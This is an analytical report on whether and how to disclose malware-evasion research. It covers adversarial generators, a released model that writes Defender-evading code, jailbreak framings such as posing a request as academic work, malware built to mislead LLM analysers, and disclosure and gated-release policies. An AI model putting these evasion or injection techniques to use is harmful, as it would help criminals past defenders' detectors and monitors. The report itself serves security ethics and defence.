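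These are ready-made samples on the ladder of artifacts, and they are less dangerous than one might expect from the numbers. The originals came from public malware collections, and every vendor can now block the altered copies. Košťál and Jureček didn't test whether the copies still work, so an unknown number may no longer run. The missing test also makes the files less useful to defenders, because a detector trained on them may learn to recognise files that couldn't have harmed anyone.

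A less obvious risk is that developers could collect altered files from the internet and train their detectors on them as harmless examples. Košťál and Jureček simulated this. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data in one test on the family set, the share of altered files that the detector missed rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Its performance on ordinary files barely changed, so its developers might not notice. Correctly labelled files, by contrast, made the detector harder to evade. The risk comes mainly from copies that circulate without labels, since anyone who downloads the dataset from its creators knows that the files are malicious.

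### The Outflank model

In 2025 Outflank, a company that sells tools for simulated attacks, openly released Dante-7B, a language model that writes programs meant to run attack code without alerting Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. A little over 8% of its attempts raised no alert. Outflank released the model alongside Kyle Avery's talk at the Black Hat security conference, as it had promised in the talk's abstract, *Training Specialist Models*. Avery confirms in Outflank's longer post that anyone can download the model from Hugging Face or try it in a demo, but he decided not to release his training code.

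Avery's reasons have more to do with access than with defence. Large AI companies restrict help with malware development, which is inconvenient for people who attack networks with their owners' permission. Using an outside company's model also raises concerns about privacy and cost. He wanted to show that a small model, which a team can run on its own machines, could beat much larger ones at a narrow task. He adds that these authorised attackers may need automation to keep up as detection improves. The post closes by advertising Outflank's commercial tools. Schneier complained about this kind of self-interest in 2001, but added that a selfish motive doesn't make the information bad.

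This release is hard to defend by Endgame's standards. Avery's post includes no defence against the model's output and mentions no warning to Microsoft. Withholding the training code does restrict others, who can't simply retrain the model when Microsoft improves its product, but they could start from scratch. Windows Central reports that Avery spent about three months and $1,500 to $1,600 on the project, and he points readers to the public software he built on. Supporters of release can reply that secrecy would achieve little if the work costs so little, but the money was never much of an obstacle. Many criminals have no specialist, and the release gives them the product of three months of a specialist's work.

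### Defences that nobody installs

Endgame publishes a defence with each attack, but the defence protects users only if somebody deploys it. Customers can't retrain a commercial detector, so the vendor has to do it. Lent and colleagues point out that retraining a model can be prohibitively expensive and that there may be no small code change that fixes the problem. In such cases, they want researchers to give users guidance so that users can reduce the risk or knowingly accept it.

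The 2026 tests suggest that some vendors haven't dealt with a kind of attack that has been public for years. Eight years after the gym came out, most of the generators fairly consistently got many altered files past certain engines on VirusTotal. Those engines aren't the vendors' full products, so this doesn't prove that customers are exposed, but it counts against the idea that publishing an attack will push every vendor to respond. Košťál and Jureček left the vendors' names out of their results because they weren't trying to compare products. That is a fair choice, but it removes the bad publicity that Schneier's argument depends on, and customers still can't tell which products to avoid.

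### When a research model resembles a product

Endgame's other safeguard was that EMBER resembled a commercial detector but was not a copy of one. The difference is sometimes large. In its developers' tests, AMG, another of the five generators, evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time but commercial products only 2.31% of the time on average. Random changes evaded the products more often, at 11.65%. Košťál and Jureček likewise found that attacks that worked against EMBER transferred poorly, especially to the leading products.

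They had more success against those products with Pesidious, which targets the gym's detector. That detector may have resembled commercial products more closely than EMBER did, or Pesidious may just make changes that those products handle badly. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

Someone with the code can also aim it at a new target, as in the invented example. MAB-Malware's developers built in support for a commercial product and report evasion rates of 32% to 48% against commercial engines. Košťál and Jureček retrained MalwareTotal to attack EMBER2024, though it then succeeded much less often. Endgame's distinction therefore supports releasing a trained generator better than it supports releasing the code that trains it. Of the five generators in the 2026 study, MalwareTotal has the highest reported evasion rates against commercial products, 92.63% and 98.52% on two unnamed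 products. It is also the one whose developers share the source code only on request.

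## The case for warning affected parties first

Supporters of coordinated vulnerability disclosure want the university group to send its method and the 150 evasive files to the vendor first and publish later, so that the vendor can improve the product before criminals read about the weakness. In the earlier inequality, publication helps users if d, the share of the harm that defenders prevent, is large enough. A private report lets the vendor raise d before attackers learn anything from the publication. How much this helps depends on whether the vendor acts and whether anyone else finds the weakness in the meantime. Both have become harder to predict since AI systems began finding software flaws in large numbers.

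### From private report to publication

The procedure comes from ordinary software security and has its own international standard, ISO 29147. For the group it would run roughly as follows:

1. The group writes privately to the vendor's security team. It includes the altered files, the version of the product it tested and enough about the method for the vendor to repeat the test.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, repeats the test and says whether it agrees that there is a problem.
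3. The two sides settle on a publication date, and the embargo runs until then.
4. The vendor changes the product and gets the change to customers.
5. The vendor and the group publish, together or separately, and tell customers how to protect themselves.

The contents of the first message matter more for a detector than for most software. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message has little use, and even thousands may lead only to an update of the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. By this reasoning, the group should send the method as well as the files, because with the files alone the vendor might block those 150 and still miss the next 150.

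Cattell and colleagues also note that a claim about a model must be statistically sound. In the group's test, 150 of 1,000 altered files got through, so the true rate for files like these is probably between 13% and 17%. If three of only 20 files had got through, the measured rate would also be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. A vendor could reasonably ask for more evidence than that before changing its product.

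Academic authors need to warn affected parties early, because reviewers read a paper before publication. Lent and colleagues discuss a dilemma from earlier work on security ethics, in which a company's researcher reviews an anonymous paper that describes a severe flaw in the company's own software. Telling the company would protect its users but betray the authors' trust in peer review. If the authors had planned from the start to warn the company, the reviewer might not face this dilemma. Posting a preprint also discloses the flaw publicly, so authors can't put their paper online while they wait for the vendor.

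### When the vendor doesn't answer

When a vendor never replies, a researcher can give notice and publish anyway, or ask a coordinator for help. One of the oldest coordinators is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case and then contact the vendor themselves.

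Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may change the date if attackers are already using the flaw, the threat is especially serious or trivial, or the fix requires changing an established standard. In its advice to vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor and allows some negotiation.

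HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, normally publishes after 60 days. Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, it publishes after 45 days if the vendor hasn't acknowledged the report within 15. The shorter deadline is sensible because delay helps users only if somebody is using it to prepare a fix. Under the security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the agreed timeline may lapse if a vendor says it will neither fix the flaw nor issue an advisory.

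A fixed disclosure date also helps when a vendor acknowledges a report but does nothing, because it carries a threat of publication. In Schneier's view, private reporting works only because of that threat.

### How long an embargo lasts

For years the best-known deadline came from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it. If it didn't, the team published on day 90, although a vendor that needed only a little longer could ask for 14 more days.

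Project Zero replaced this policy on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team also dropped the extra 30 days and the grace period. Under the old policy, a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113, so users had 30 days to install it, compared with seven now. If a vendor patches on day 47, users have 13 more days than before, because publication moves from day 77 to day 90.

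Three days later Anthropic, an AI company that uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, shortened its own disclosure deadline. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces it from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. The policy itself, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension for a vendor that is making progress.

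| Policy | Normal time before publication | Extension | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 (February 2027) and 30 (January 2028) | None, apart from rare exceptions | Google's separate policy applies |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high or critical severity, 45 for the rest | 14 days | 7 days |
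| HiddenLayer | 60 days | 30 days in special circumstances | May publish sooner |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | None | 7 days |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about two things that matter for detectors. Anthropic gives less time for severe flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity shouldn't affect the deadline, because it changes how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic also waits after a patch, generally for 30 days, before publishing full technical details. Project Zero dropped a similar delay because it thinks attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

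OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended by default, though the company kept the right to publish when it saw a public interest in doing so. OpenAI was patient with vendors because it expected its models, as they improved, to find more complex bugs, which might take longer to fix. A year and a half later, Project Zero and Anthropic instead cited AI progress as a reason to hurry vendors.

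HiddenLayer asks others to wait longer before disclosing flaws than it waits itself. Researchers who find a flaw in its own products, which include AI Detection & Response and a scanner for models, must give it at least 90 days' notice before telling anyone else. In return, it promises not to take legal action over accidental violations made in good faith. The promise covers only researchers who test products on HiddenLayer's list and follow its rules.

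Besides setting deadlines, researchers can put pressure on a vendor by announcing that they have reported a flaw. In July 2025, Project Zero said it would try naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, while withholding the details (Willis, 2025). For ordinary software, this reveals very little. It would reveal more about a detector, because the fact that someone has evaded the product is close to being the whole finding, and it would tell attackers which product to work on.

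### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a critical flaw in an online store in April 2026 and was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. With a language model's help, he also took 30 minutes to build a working exploit from the published changes to React, a widely used web framework, which would once have taken experienced specialists days.

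Companies that receive or send many reports describe the same trend as Anand, who chose his examples to make a case. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, now gets 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. This is a count, not a share of all reports, so part of the increase may come from people sending more reports. Anthropic also says it sees the same flaws rediscovered more often, but gives no rate.

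The risk that attackers will independently find a flaw is a reason to keep embargoes short. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 10% in any 30-day period. Over a 90-day embargo, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If AI tools raise the 30-day chance to 30%, the 90-day chance becomes 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Cutting the embargo to 30 days brings the risk back to 30%, but it helps only if vendors can prepare a fix that quickly.

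Many vendors can't yet meet a shorter disclosure deadline. Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate change would expose flaws they hadn't fixed. They also feared that they would have to fix bugs reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they were bound to miss. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because of these objections. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, predicted that maintainers were "just going to burn out and give up".

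Anthropic's own figures lend some support to that worry. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and some projects may have fixed flaws without telling anyone, but a private warning doesn't guarantee a fix. Anthropic hadn't always kept to its old deadline either. It still had not published some severe flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

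These arguments apply only partly to detectors. A software patch often reveals the faulty line of code. An updated detector reveals less, although an attacker with both versions could compare their verdicts on the same files. An embargo can't protect the general idea of altering malware to fool a model, which has been public for years, but two groups are unlikely to build the same generator independently. A longer embargo is therefore probably less risky for the generator than for a software bug, provided there is a fix to wait for.

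Project Zero's new policy suits detectors in one respect: it avoids disputes over whether a problem is fixed, because fixes no longer affect the publication date. The team will still track fixes, but it used to argue with vendors about whether a bug counted as fixed, sometimes over several rounds of messages. With a detector the argument could go on much longer, since the vendor might cut the attack's success rate from 15% to 5% and call the problem solved.

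### Cylance and Proofpoint

The system for recording software flaws has dealt with machine-learning detectors before. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber found a way past the malware detector made by the antivirus company Cylance. CERT/CC issued a Vulnerability Note, a public notice about a flaw. But Cattell and colleagues report that the case did not receive a number in CVE, the standard catalogue of publicly known software flaws, which the non-profit MITRE manages.

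A weakness in a system made by Proofpoint, an email security company, received the identifier CVE-2019-20634. Cattell and colleagues call it the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. An attacker with enough example messages and the system's scores for them could train a copy of the model, then look for weaknesses in the copy. Cattell and colleagues doubt that this is a straightforward security flaw, because the attacker needs a great many examples. The remedy was to limit the information the system gave out.

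Cattell and colleagues class the Proofpoint case as an infrastructure problem and the Cylance case as a failure of model design. Proofpoint could hide the scores without changing how its model classified email. A model that has learned to rely on the wrong features may need retraining or a new design, because no single line of code is at fault. This difference may explain why one case fitted the catalogue better than the other, though they don't say so. They do say the existing system has little precedent for judging the impact of either.

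The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability adds to the difficulty. It covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. A detector that passes a malicious file is arguably not harmed in any of these ways, since it keeps running as before and the harm falls on the computer it was supposed to protect. Organisations use CVE entries to check whether they run an affected product, so a customer may never hear of a flaw that has no entry.

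When a detector runs on the vendor's servers, a group that warns the vendor first may lose the ability to prove its claim. Customers usually can't see which version they are using, and once the vendor has changed it, nobody outside the company can reproduce the original result. The group should keep dated records of its tests, and it could ask the vendor to confirm the result in writing before changing anything.

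### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate procedure for models, which they call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD). It replaces the vulnerability with a wider notion, the flaw, which they define as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. They include bias and other social harms, which have no place in the CVE catalogue. CFD adds four things to ordinary coordinated disclosure:

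- An extended model card, a document in which the vendor sets out what the model is for, what inputs it should handle and where its known limits are.
- A way to widen that scope when people commonly use the model for something the vendor didn't foresee.
- An independent panel that settles disputes and unusual cases.
- Automated checks that help people report a problem and reproduce it.

Suppose the vendor in the invented example had published such a card, promising to detect known malware even after small changes to the file. The group could then submit its 1,000 files, and an automated test could run them through the product and confirm the 15% figure. If the vendor replied that every detector misses something, the panel would decide whether 15% fell outside what the card promised.

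The panel may be the most useful part for evasion research. Cattell and colleagues warn that a vendor could reject a valid report by claiming that the system is operating within normal parameters, and outsiders would have no way to check. They also warn that a report could look damning but reveal no real flaw. The vendor and the researcher both have an interest in the outcome, so neither is well placed to judge. In software security, MITRE already plays a similar role by handling disputes about CVE entries that the issuing organisations can't resolve.

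CFD's weak point is that the vendor writes the card. A cautious company could list deliberately altered files as a known limitation, which would make evasion expected behaviour rather than a flaw. A wider scope that covers unforeseen uses wouldn't necessarily help, because an attack isn't a use in the ordinary sense. Vendors might still hesitate to list such a limitation, because it would look bad beside their claims to stop previously unseen malware.

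The automated check is also hard to build. It can confirm that a product lets an altered file through, but not that the file still does harm. When Cattell and colleagues published the proposal in 2024, they had not yet tried it in practice but were planning a pilot. They point out that software security also took years to reach its present state. The CVE catalogue began in 1999, but the standard lists of products and weaknesses and the system for scoring severity did not appear until the mid-2000s.

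### Many vendors, or none

So far the group has had only one vendor to warn, but its generator, like Endgame's gym, may work on dozens of products. The group could test as many products as possible and warn the vendors whose products fail, but vendors whose products it couldn't test would get no warning. Writing to every vendor would be fairer, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

Under a clause for findings that affect many projects at once, Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public. The clause sets no deadline, so one slow vendor could delay the rest. Project Zero has no such rule, but it made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and says it will occasionally make others.

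In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the makers of several versions of Linux, to give them time to patch a flaw called Dirty Frag. The Decoder reports that the embargo collapsed within hours because other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw. None of the makers had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Five days is a short embargo, and a group that wants to warn dozens of antivirus companies would need much longer.

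A coordinator such as CERT/CC could take over some of this work. It has experience contacting vendors and sets one publication date, so the group doesn't have to negotiate with each company separately. The group would still have to decide what to send the vendors. The altered files and a description may be enough for most of them, and every copy of the generator the group sends out could leak.

Warning the affected parties is harder still when nobody maintains an open model. Anyone may have built a copy of an open detector into a product, and there is no list of the people who did. Even if the original developers publish a better version, they can't update the copies. Lent and colleagues discuss a comparable hypothetical case, in which patients still have an implanted medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would respect the patients' right to know,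 but it could also worry them about a device that nobody can repair. If attackers would probably use the information, a researcher can instead tell only a CERT (one of the emergency response teams that handle such reports) or a trusted community of specialists.

For obsolete software with no active maintainer, HiddenLayer publishes after 45 days. With nobody to prepare a fix, the wait is hard to justify unless the researcher uses it to find companies that still use the software and work out how they can protect themselves. If a detector has been abandoned, the group could ask the website that hosts the model to put a warning on its download page, and tell users to add a second detector or stop relying on the first. The group could do both without releasing its generator.

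## The case for publishing the paper and restricting the tool

Once any embargo ends, supporters of restricted release would have the university group publish its paper, including the method, but give the generator's code only to people who pass a check. Reviewers, vendors and customers would learn about the weakness, while attackers who can't build such a tool wouldn't get one ready-made. The plan works only if turning the paper into a working tool is hard and the check keeps attackers out.

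### Separating the knowledge from the means

In the earlier inequality, a paper should raise q, the chance that attackers use the method after publication, less than a working tool does. Suppose the chance without publication, p, is 0.5. If the group publishes only the paper and q is 0.6, defenders must prevent 17% of the harm to justify publication. If the group also releases the generator and q rises to 0.9, they must prevent 44%.

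The gap between those figures shrinks if attackers can easily rebuild the tool from the paper, perhaps with the help of AI. Lent and colleagues object that withholding code hurts busy defenders most. Gated access partly addresses this, because defenders who pass the check get the code.

*ALIBI* (2026) describes malware that carries misleading signs of legitimacy to fool the language models that analyse it. The paper describes this misleading content only in abstract terms and includes no exploit code, malware samples or ready-to-copy generator. Its stated goal is to let defenders and researchers test their own analysers, but they would have to build the test themselves.

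Reviewers also find it hard to judge an attack's strength without the tool. *Whetstones*, which withholds its attack program, tries to address this by running the program against commercial security products and measuring its strength by their verdicts. This is better than testing only against the authors' own detector, but readers still have to trust the authors' account of the test.

*DroidBreaker*, a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, shows that outsiders can't check some claims about an attack without its code. It compares ten earlier attacks and lists public code for only five. For four of the other five, it could not verify whether the attack reliably produced an app that could be built. Where code was available, it found faults that the original papers had missed. One attack, ADE, often produced apps that crashed or couldn't run.

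### Asking the authors for the code

Pierazzi and colleagues keep the code and data for their Android attack in a private repository and explain on their project website how to request access. They offer the code to "other researchers" in one part of their paper and to "other academic researchers" in another, so it is unclear whether an antivirus company would qualify. In the same paper, they themselves complain that the code for a rival attack is unavailable and that its description lacks the details needed to re-evaluate it.

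Pierazzi and colleagues reported that every app their attack tool produced without an error evaded the detector, and they argued that the tool's design preserved the app's behaviour. *DroidBreaker*, which lists the attack's code as available, found that the technique often produces apps that are malformed or don't work. Restricting code therefore needn't prevent an independent check, although this one came years later.

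*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) presents MalGuise, a tool that alters Windows malware, and cites earlier papers as precedent for sharing its code only with verified academic researchers. The paper also suggests that blue teams, who defend an organisation's network, could add MalGuise to their toolkit. Few blue team members are academic researchers, so most would not qualify for access to the code.

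Researchers can also restrict a tool after coordinated disclosure. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that Gmail uses. The researchers got permission from the Gmail team before testing the live system, then worked with the team on a fix. By the time they published, none of the attacks in the paper still worked against the deployed system. They released the code for their defence but withheld the attack code because criminals might use it in real malware, and they invited universities to request it. Since Gmail is already fixed, keeping the code private mainly protects other companies whose detectors have similar weaknesses.

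Most of these papers say little about how the check works. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) is much clearer. It studies malicious skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, found in public registries. Anyone who wants the full malicious code must:

- give an institutional affiliation and a verifiable academic or industry security email address
- briefly describe the intended research
- promise not to pass the files on
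- acknowledge how far the problems in the dataset have been fixed

The first condition is the only one that the authors can easily check. A dishonest applicant can invent a research project and break a promise, though a signed request may make it easier to hold a real institution responsible. People without access to the collected files can use the published search and detection tools to look for malicious skills currently in the registries. An attacker could do the same, so the conditions limit access to the collected files more effectively than access to malicious skills that are still online.

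*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withholds the exact prompts that got language models to produce harmful material. Its release statement names the general approaches, such as presenting a request as academic work, because earlier papers already describe them. Researchers can request the full artifacts from the author, and verified AI safety researchers can request summaries of two test objectives that the paper also withholds. The statement doesn't explain how the author verifies researchers.

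Owiredu-Ashley did not warn any vendors before publication, reasoning that the approaches are widely known and that the tests found no new technical vulnerability. That is reasonable for the general approaches, but Owiredu-Ashley also says in the statement that the exact prompts could help attackers. If so, they could help vendors too, and Owiredu-Ashley could have sent them privately. Owiredu-Ashley also lists a model trained to write attack prompts among the paper's releases. This would be like the university group withholding the 150 evasive files but publishing the generator.

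A request procedure also needs somebody to answer. Košťál and Jureček succeeded in getting MalwareTotal, but that is little evidence of how often such requests work. Authors change jobs and email addresses, and few have reason to keep supporting old code. If nobody replies, restricted code is no more useful to defenders than code that was never released.

### Use agreements and gated downloads

A website can help control access, as Hugging Face does with the gated prompts in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. The paper's code and labels are open to everyone. Other people had already released the prompts, some under a licence that allows anyone to redistribute them. Someone refused access could try those original sources, so the gate restricts a convenient combined copy more than the prompts themselves.

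A use agreement goes further by controlling what people do with an artifact after they receive it, which can get in the way of honest work. *RS-Del* (2023) developed a defence against small changes to malware files. The researchers had access to a malware dataset called VTFeed, but its terms prohibited them from loading it onto their own high-performance computing cluster. The rule may have reduced the risk of a leak, but it also limited the computing power that legitimate users could apply to the data.

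### Disarmed files and features without files

Authors can also limit what they release instead of who receives it. The EMBER dataset, for example, includes features but not the programs they describe. However, *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) points out that researchers without the programs have trouble developing better features or testing evasion attacks that produce real programs.

SOREL-20M, a dataset from Sophos and the security company ReversingLabs, is less restrictive. It has features for nearly 20 million files and complete copies of 9,919,251 malicious ones. Harang and Rudd disarmed these copies by setting two header fields to zero so that Windows won't run them. They left out copies of the harmless files because of possible intellectual property problems, and acknowledge that this makes it harder to compare detectors. A researcher testing a detector that uses new features can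 measure how much of the malware it catches, but needs harmless files from elsewhere to measure false alarms.

The dataset has terms of use, but its listing on Amazon's cloud service, Sophos AI's *Sophos/ReversingLabs 20 Million malware detection dataset*, requires no subscription and lets people download the files without an account. Nobody has to give a name, describe a project or wait for a reply, so all the protection against misuse comes from the state of the files.

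Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) admits that a skilled attacker could make the disabled malware work again or learn from it. It argues that attackers have easier and cheaper sources, that the servers the malware reports to have probably been shut down, and that antivirus companies will recognise most of the samples. These are good arguments for releasing old malware that is already in circulation.

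Disarming malware before releasing it does little to hide the working original. SOREL-20M identifies each disarmed file by a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the working original. This helps vendors recognise the malware, but it also lets anyone with access to a large malware collection look up the original. For another dataset that came without raw files, *RS-Del* used the hashes to get the malicious files from VirusShare, a public repository.

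Disarming the university group's altered files would withhold more than disarming the SOREL-20M files did, because no public collection has copies of the altered files unless the group has uploaded them somewhere. Vendors could still study how the files were altered but couldn't run them to see whether they worked.

### Shellter

Shellter, a commercial evasion tool, had stricter access controls than most academic authors could manage. Red teams, which attack an organisation's network with its permission, use Shellter to get their software past antivirus products. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER*, reputable sellers of such tools, including the Shellter Project, limit the countries they sell to, investigate the organisations that want to buy, and set licence terms. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the Shellter Project said that its "rigorous vetting process"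 had prevented leaks since it launched Shellter Pro Plus in February 2023.

The gate failed in spring 2025:

- **16 April:** The Shellter Project released version 11.0 of Shellter Elite, one of its paid products.
- **Late April:** Criminals began using it to hide Lumma, a program that steals information from infected computers.
- **May:** Other criminals sent YouTube creators fake sponsorship offers with a Shellter-protected program attached. On 16 May, a post on X showed a copy of Elite for sale on a forum.
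- **Mid-June:** Elastic identified several of these campaigns.
- **3 July:** Elastic published its report, a date given by Tom's Hardware, along with a tool that extracts the hidden malware.

Every sample for which Elastic Security Labs listed licence data had the same expiry time, on 17 April 2026. If Shellter generates a different time for each licence, the criminals were probably all using a single leaked copy. The Shellter Project then confirmed that a company which had recently bought licences had leaked its copy, although SecurityWeek reports the Shellter Project as saying that somebody stole the copy from a customer. The difference matters for designing checks on buyers, because an honest organisation can still be bad at protecting its files.

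In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *This top security platform is being hacked to carry out malware threats*, the Shellter Project called Elastic's conduct "reckless and unprofessional" and said that Elastic had known about the problem for several months and kept quiet. Elastic's report doesn't support that timing. It dates the discovery to mid-June, less than three weeks before publication. Criminals had been using the tool for nearly ten weeks by the time the report was published.

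The complaint still has some merit. SecurityWeek reports that the Shellter Project first noticed a problem when Elastic's products began detecting files made with Elite, and that it postponed a new version to add a patch. But the project could identify the customer only after Elastic had published its report and supplied samples. An earlier warning might have let the project cut that customer off sooner.

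According to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers abuse Shellter Elite after software leak, vendor confirms*, the Shellter Project admitted that its update had no effect on the leaked version that criminals already had.

Elastic also had a reason to be careful about what it shared, because it sells security products and predicted in its report that the Shellter Project would change its tool to avoid the detection methods described there. Coordinated disclosure ordinarily depends on the company that receives the warning using it to make users safer, but a detailed warning could have helped the Shellter Project evade Elastic's products. Elastic could perhaps have sent only the licence expiry time, which might have been enough to find the customer without revealing how Elastic detected the files.

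Shellter's licence provided a second safeguard. Elastic found that the expiry time works as a kill switch, so an unmodified copy loses most of its functions once the licence runs out. This is useful for a compiled program, though a capable attacker may be able to remove the check. It would help the university group much less if the group shared source code, because any recipient could delete it.

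The company says vetting kept the tool away from criminals for about two years, which an open release could not have done. But secrecy also left defenders less prepared when the tool leaked. Elastic Security Labs says that antivirus products generally detect Shellter's limited free version better, whereas some samples made with the leaked Elite copy still had very low detection rates on VirusTotal when Elastic published its findings. The free version also has fewer features, so its availability probably explains only part of the difference. The seller of a restricted evasion tool could reduce the damage from a leak by giving antivirus companies samples of the tool's output in advance, although paying customers might object.

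### How many people to let in

The Shellter leak probably took one careless or dishonest customer, and the risk grows with the number of copies. If each recipient independently has a chance r of leaking the tool, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the tool (r = 1%), the chance of a leak is about 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. In the earlier example, defenders had to prevent 17% of the harm to justify publishing the paper and 44% to justify releasing everything. If a leak does as much harm as an open release, they would have to prevent about 24% to justify a gated release to 20 recipients. With 100 recipients, they would have to prevent about 37%, so the gate would lose most of its benefit.

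More recipients should also mean more defenders who can use the tool, but some would do more good with it than others. A large antivirus vendor can improve a product that protects millions of people, while another university may only reproduce the result. The group could therefore get much of the defensive benefit by giving the generator to a few major vendors and one or two independent researchers to check its claims. The academics-only rule in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* is nearly the opposite.

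### Who gets left out

Limiting access to a few major vendors would invite the complaint that access restrictions favour large institutions. The invitation to universities in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* doesn't mention small antivirus companies or researchers without an employer. Owiredu-Ashley, who lists "Independent Researcher" as an affiliation, might have trouble meeting some of the access conditions that other authors have set.

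Harang and Rudd describe a similar problem with malware data. Many sources are commercial, and their cost leads researchers to test detectors on extremely small datasets. Harang and Rudd argue that large public datasets let smaller organisations contribute to image recognition and language processing, and they hoped SOREL-20M would do the same for malware detection. Restricting access to the data would have undermined that purpose.

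Access restrictions often exclude the people who would gain most from the code. A large vendor can assign engineers to rebuild an attack from the paper, but a company with three security staff probably can't. A small, unknown company is also hard to vet, and a criminal can set up a convincing website for a fake one. An email address from a famous university is easier to check, but it is little evidence that the person will keep the code safe.

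Authors can make access rules fairer without opening the tool to everyone. *Do Not Mention This to the User* accepts an industry security address as well as an academic one, and it publishes its conditions, so applicants know what they need to provide. A national CERT could vouch for small companies it already works with. These measures would help established small teams more than newcomers, who have nobody to vouch for them.

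The university group could also avoid handing out copies by running the generator on its own server. A vendor would send in malware that its product already detects, get the altered versions back and test them privately. The group could limit how many files each user submits and withdraw access from anyone who misused the service. Altered files could still leak, but the generator would stay with the group. The group would have to defend the server against intruders and find someone to run it after the students who built it graduated.

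## What conferences, platforms and laws require, and what authors do

If the university group wants to publish its work on the generator at a leading security conference, it has to follow the conference's rules. Organisers now expect authors to think about the risks of their work and to warn the companies it affects. Some also expect authors to share their code unless they have a good reason not to, which could push the group to release a generator it would rather keep private.

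### USENIX Security 2026

USENIX, which runs one of the four leading academic security conferences, required every paper submitted to its August 2026 symposium to include an ethics appendix and an open science appendix, each up to a page long. Papers missing either one could be rejected without review.

For the ethics appendix, authors normally carried out a stakeholder analysis, in which they listed the people and organisations their work could affect, the possible harm to each and what they had done to reduce it. The university group's list would include the vendor, its customers and the students who handle the malware. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that disclosing tools or methods can enable attackers, so the list should also include customers of companies whose products the group never tested.

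Authors also had to justify two decisions, one to do the research and one to publish it. Separating them is sensible for evasion tools, because a group might have good reasons to build one and test it in a lab but weak reasons to give it to everybody.

USENIX told authors not to assume that a similar paper's ethical argument also applied to their own paper, because circumstances and knowledge change. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* cites earlier papers as precedent for sharing its code only with academics. Under the USENIX rule, it would have needed more justification than precedent.

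In its guidelines, USENIX also asks researchers and reviewers to accept that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. This resembles the antivirus industry's old advice, but USENIX applies it to individual projects rather than to all evasion research. A conference can do little to enforce this, because authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere.

### Sharing code before defences exist

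Authors had to make their artifacts available at submission, so that reviewers could use them, and keep them public after acceptance. Anyone who withheld an artifact had to explain why in the open-science appendix. USENIX's examples of possible reasons included licensing restrictions, harm to the people studied, and the need to keep attackers from using an adversarial method "before defenses are deployed".

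The exception for adversarial methods works well for a software bug, because the vendor releases a patch and most of the danger passes, but it is harder to apply to the generator. If the vendor cut the generator's success rate from 15% to 5%, a reviewer could say that a defence was now in place and ask for the code. On that reading, the group would have to release the generator while many products were still exposed. The group could reply that 5% is still too high and that the makers of dozens of other detectors have done nothing yet, but by that standard the exception might never end.

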